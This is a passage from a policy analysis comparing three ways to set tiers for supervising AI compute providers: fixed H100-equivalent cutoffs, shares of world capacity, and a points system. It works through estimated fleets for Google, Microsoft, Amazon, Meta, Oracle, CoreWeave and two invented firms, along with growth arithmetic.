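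The first scheme sets its cutoffs at fixed numbers of H100-equivalents. A firm gets a permanent team at 1 million, a yearly examination at 100,000 and an examination every two or three years at 10,000. Smaller firms only register.

Scheme two sets the cutoffs at 5 percent, 0.5 percent and 0.05 percent of world capacity. That capacity was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so schemes one and two start with identical cutoffs and differ later only because the industry grows. Scheme three gives each firm points for what it does and how hard it would be to replace.

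### The inputs

The latest full set of ownership estimates is for the end of 2025. The schemes should ideally count the capacity a firm operates, but the estimates cover the capacity it owns, so this section uses ownership as a proxy.

| Firm | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Share of world total | Largest site (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% | Over 100,000 (assumed) |
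| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% | Over 300,000 |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 12.5% | About 700,000 |
| Meta | About 2.25 million | 11% | Over 300,000 |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | Just over 5% | About 510,000 |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4.3% | 73,000 (assumed) |
| Mid-sized neocloud (invented) | 35,000 | 0.17% | 35,000 (assumed) |
| Small reseller (invented) | Owns none, resells 1,500 | 0% | None |

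The CoreWeave figure is an Epoch AI estimate with a 90 percent range of 811,000 to 866,000. About 781,000 of the total was running at the end of 2025, and the rest was waiting for power.

The neocloud's chip count is calculated from its assumed power supply of 40 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 510,000 H100-equivalents and 590 megawatts of power for computing equipment in March 2026, or 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, the neocloud would have 34,560. An Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power, according to Epoch AI. Its ratio of 636 per megawatt would give the neocloud about 25,000. CoreWeave's running fleet averaged 919 per megawatt, which would give the neocloud about 37,000. All three results put the neocloud in the same tier.

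The ratio also changes over time because newer chips do more computing per megawatt. CoreWeave's ratio rose by about a third in 2025, so a supervisor that converted megawatts into chips would need to update its conversion at least once a year.

Forty megawatts is a plausible size for a mid-sized neocloud. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that CoreWeave is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 averaged less than 57,000 H100-equivalents each, and the eighth largest of them had at most about 106,000.

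The site figures are less consistent, and some date from 2026. Epoch AI lists Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus among the sites that have held the record for computing capacity. Both apparently held it after June 2025, when it stood at 300,000. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 in August 2024, and Google has presumably built or expanded a site past 100,000 since then. The figure for CoreWeave assumes that its largest site has a tenth of the company's 850 megawatts.

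### How scheme three gives points

| Points | Largest cluster | Capacity rented to outside frontier developers | Time tenants need to replace the provider | Most valuable models stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | At least 100,000 | At least 100,000 | More than a month | A leading developer's current models |
| 2 | 25,000 to 100,000 | 25,000 to 100,000 | A week to a month | Other models of high commercial value |
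| 1 | 5,000 to 25,000 | 5,000 to 25,000 | A day to a week | Customers' ordinary models |
| 0 | Under 5,000 | Under 5,000 | Less than a day | None of much value |

The cluster thresholds reflect how long a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take. It would last about a month on 100,000 H100s, four months on 25,000 and 19 months on 5,000.

A firm's highest score on any indicator sets its tier. Three points mean continuous supervision, two mean a yearly examination, one means an examination every two or three years, and zero means registration.

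| Firm | Largest cluster | Frontier developers | Hard to replace | Models stored | Highest score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Amazon | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Oracle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| CoreWeave | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Mid-sized neocloud | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
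| Small reseller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second column is only partly based on evidence. Epoch AI has identified OpenAI's and Anthropic's main suppliers, but nobody publishes how much each one supplies. CoreWeave would reach 100,000 H100-equivalents if it provided 6 percent of the 1.74 million that OpenAI was using. The neocloud is assumed to rent 10,000 to a frontier developer.

The scores for replacement time and stored models are guesses, and a real supervisor would have to ask the customers. Google and Amazon score high on replacement time partly because they design many of their own chips, so a customer that left might have to adapt its software as well as find spare machines. The guesses about stored models are better for the hyperscalers with cloud businesses, since their clouds all offer customers access to outside developers' models, according to Epoch AI.

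### Where each firm lands

| Firm | Scheme one: fixed number | Scheme two: share | Scheme three: points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous |
| Microsoft | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous |
| Amazon | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous |
| Meta | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous |
| Oracle | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous |
| CoreWeave | Yearly | Yearly | Continuous |
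| Mid-sized neocloud | Every two or three years | Every two or three years | Yearly |
| Small reseller | Registration | Registration | Registration |

CoreWeave falls 15 percent below scheme one's cutoff for a permanent supervisory team. Scheme three would assign it a team because its customer OpenAI has work that would be hard to move to another provider and models that would be valuable to a thief. Scheme three's result seems better, although it depends on contracts and stored models that outsiders can't check.

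CoreWeave's tier under scheme two also depends on which chips count. It had 4.3 percent of all the chips sold by the end of 2025. But it installs chips quickly, so its share of the chips running was higher, at 4.9 percent if 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide or 6.5 percent if 12 million were. A 6.5 percent share would put it in the top tier with no additional chips.

Larger firms resell some of CoreWeave's capacity. If the law counted that capacity toward those firms instead, CoreWeave would still be in the yearly tier unless they took more than 88 percent of its fleet. The hypothetical neocloud would fall to registration under scheme one if a company such as Microsoft took more than 71 percent of its capacity. That could easily happen, because a single large contract can fill a neocloud of that size.

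The neocloud moves up under scheme three because all its chips are in one building. If it spread them equally over four sites, its largest cluster would have fewer than 9,000 H100-equivalents, and its highest score would be 1. That makes sense if the supervisor is worried about large training runs, but it also lets a firm lower its tier by splitting up its machines.

Meta has mainly used its chips itself and scores nothing for outside developers or replacement time, but it stays in the top tier because it has a very large cluster and its own models to protect. If the points were added up instead, and a yearly examination covered totals from 5 to 8, Meta would be in the same tier as the neocloud, which has about one sixty-fifth of its capacity. If schemes one and two counted only capacity that a firm rents out, Meta might only have to register.

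Under scheme one, counting the 1,500 H100-equivalents that the reseller rents out would not change its tier, because regular examinations start at 10,000.

### How quickly a fixed cutoff loses its meaning

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) reports that world computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a separate Epoch AI estimate that the capacity chip sellers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate, so the two estimates are consistent.

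Suppose a firm has a tenth of the capacity needed to reach a cutoff and grows as fast as the world total. The time it takes to reach the cutoff is the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of yearly growth:

ln 10 ÷ ln 2.6 = 2.303 ÷ 0.956 ≈ 2.4 years

Each cutoff in scheme one is ten times the one below it, so a firm that grew at the same rate as the industry would move up a tier every 2.4 years. A company with 10,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would get a permanent team in less than five years with no change in its share of the world's computing capacity.

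The answer isn't very sensitive to the growth rate. It is 2.5 years at 2.5-fold annual growth, 1.9 years at the 3.3-fold rate that Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 for the period since 2022, and 3.3 years if capacity only doubles each year. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

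A cutoff of 1 million H100-equivalents would have covered only Google in mid-2024, but all five hyperscalers eighteen months later. In mid-2024 Google had about 1.24 million, Microsoft 660,000, Meta 400,000 and Amazon 290,000, according to figures from Epoch AI that Voronoi published. The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, because Epoch AI used 16-bit speeds for the earlier set and left out Amazon's own chips, but those differences can't account for most of the increase.

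CoreWeave has probably passed the cutoff since then. At 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt, its 1,500 megawatts at the end of June 2026 come to about 1.3 million. Under scheme one, it would have moved from yearly examinations to a permanent team within six months of the first sorting.

### Shares, yearly resets and the economy

The table shows where three top cutoffs would fall if world capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year. The first is fixed at 1 million H100-equivalents, the second is 5 percent of world capacity, and the third starts at 1 million and rises with nominal GDP, at the recent American rate of about 6 percent a year.

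| End of year | World total | Fixed cutoff, as a share of the total | Smallest fleet at the end of 2025 that would have reached 1 million | 5 percent cutoff | GDP-indexed cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 5% | 1,000,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 2026 | 52 million | 1.9% | 385,000 | 2.6 million | 1.06 million |
| 2027 | 135 million | 0.7% | 148,000 | 6.8 million | 1.12 million |
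| 2028 | 352 million | 0.3% | 57,000 | 17.6 million | 1.19 million |

These calculations are not forecasts. At today's 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 352 million H100-equivalents would need about 400 gigawatts for the computing equipment alone, so chips would have to become far more efficient or growth would have to slow.

Indexing to GDP would hardly help. A firm now at a tenth of the cutoff would reach it in about 2.6 years with indexing instead of 2.4 without, a delay of two months. GDP measures prices and output across the economy, while computing capacity rises because companies buy more chips and each new chip is faster. The Federal Reserve's plan for bank cutoffs would also update them only every five years. At the present rate, computing capacity would grow almost 120-fold in that time, while GDP would grow by about a third.

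A share-based cutoff rises automatically as the world's capacity grows. It also limits the supervisor's workload, because at most 20 firms can each have 5 percent of that capacity and at most 200 can each have 0.5 percent. Its classifications would probably have been fairly stable in the past. The world total in mid-2024 was perhaps 3.7 million H100-equivalents, so even Amazon had more than 5 percent and would already have been in the top tier.

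But a firm's share of world compute can fall even while the firm is growing fast. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents in a single quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than twice what CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. In June 2026 CoreWeave had 1.3 million, about 4 percent of the estimated world total. Under scheme two it would have stayed in the yearly tier, even though it had added over half a million H100-equivalents in six months.

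On these figures, a company could have more than three times Google's 2025 fleet by the end of 2028 and still fall below the 5 percent cutoff for a permanent team, however dangerous that much computing might be. H100-equivalents may understate the increase. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the same number of H100-equivalents could do almost 80 percent more agent work than a year earlier.

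A share-based cutoff also requires an accurate world total. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate from July 2026 that more than 60 large data centers came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed capacity. That implies a total of about 44 million. Growth of 2.6-fold a year from 20 million at the end of 2025 would give only about 35 million by July 2026. The gap may arise because the 12 million includes sites still under construction. A 5 percent cutoff would be 1.7 million or 2.2 million H100-equivalents, depending on which total is right, and a company between the two couldn't know its tier.

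A yearly reset would avoid that problem by turning the share into a published number. Suppose the supervisor announced each January that the top cutoff for the year was 5 percent of world capacity at the end of December. The cutoff for 2026 would be 1 million, and companies could plan around it. But by the following December, 1 million would be only 1.9 percent of world capacity, and the cutoff would then jump to 2.6 million. A firm that had passed 1 million in the autumn might get a permanent team for a few months and lose it in January.

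Old data would make the slippage worse. If the supervisor still had only the 2025 total in January 2027, it would publish 1 million again, and the cutoff would fall to 0.7 percent by the end of that year.

It would be better to base each year's cutoff on the supervisor's forecast of world capacity at mid-year. For 2026 the cutoff would have been about 1.6 million, which is 8 percent of world capacity in January and 3 percent in December. If the cutoff were reset every quarter, its share of world capacity would fall by only about a fifth between resets, but companies would get less warning. In either case, the supervisor could wait a year before withdrawing a permanent team, so that one reset didn't immediately undo the last.

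Scheme three has the same weakness as scheme one if its thresholds stay fixed. In September 2024, the record for a single site was 100,000 H100-equivalents, and New Carlisle later had seven times as many. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the invented neocloud grew with the industry, it would reach 100,000 at its one site in about 13 months and get a permanent team, despite having less than 0.2 percent of world capacity. The supervisor could instead define a large cluster relative to the current record, for example as a seventh of it. It should also keep a fixed threshold if it worries about any training run of 10²⁶ operations, however common such runs become.

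### Doubling or halving the top cutoff

| Top cutoff under scheme one | Firms in the example with a permanent team |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | The five hyperscalers and CoreWeave |
| 1 million | The five hyperscalers |
| 2 million | Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta |

Halving the cutoff adds CoreWeave, and doubling it removes Oracle. Outside the example, halving it would also add xAI, which owned about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Cutoffs of 2.5 and 10 percent have the same effect under scheme two.

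At the present growth rate, a factor-of-two error in the cutoff amounts to less than nine months of growth. If legislators spent a year debating whether the number should be 1 million or 2 million, the industry would more than double in the meantime. A supervisor could correct a poor first choice fairly quickly if it had the power to reset the cutoff without a new law.

Oracle has just over 1 million H100-equivalents, so even if the cutoff doesn't change, a small error in that estimate could put it below the line. Under scheme two, an error in the world total could do the same. If that total were 22 million instead of 20 million, Oracle would need 1.1 million to reach 5 percent.

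Six of the eight firms, the five hyperscalers and the reseller, stay in the same tier under all three schemes at the original cutoffs. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also stay in the top tier when the cutoff doubles, though Meta exceeds the doubled cutoff by only about 12 percent. The tiers of CoreWeave and the mid-sized neocloud depend on the scheme, and the inputs for these two firms are also the weakest.

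The reseller's placement is stable because its capacity and all its scores are at or near zero. That reason is less reassuring, since they would stay there even if half its customers had given false names. An examiner would inspect the reseller only as part of a random check or after a complaint from someone its customers had attacked.
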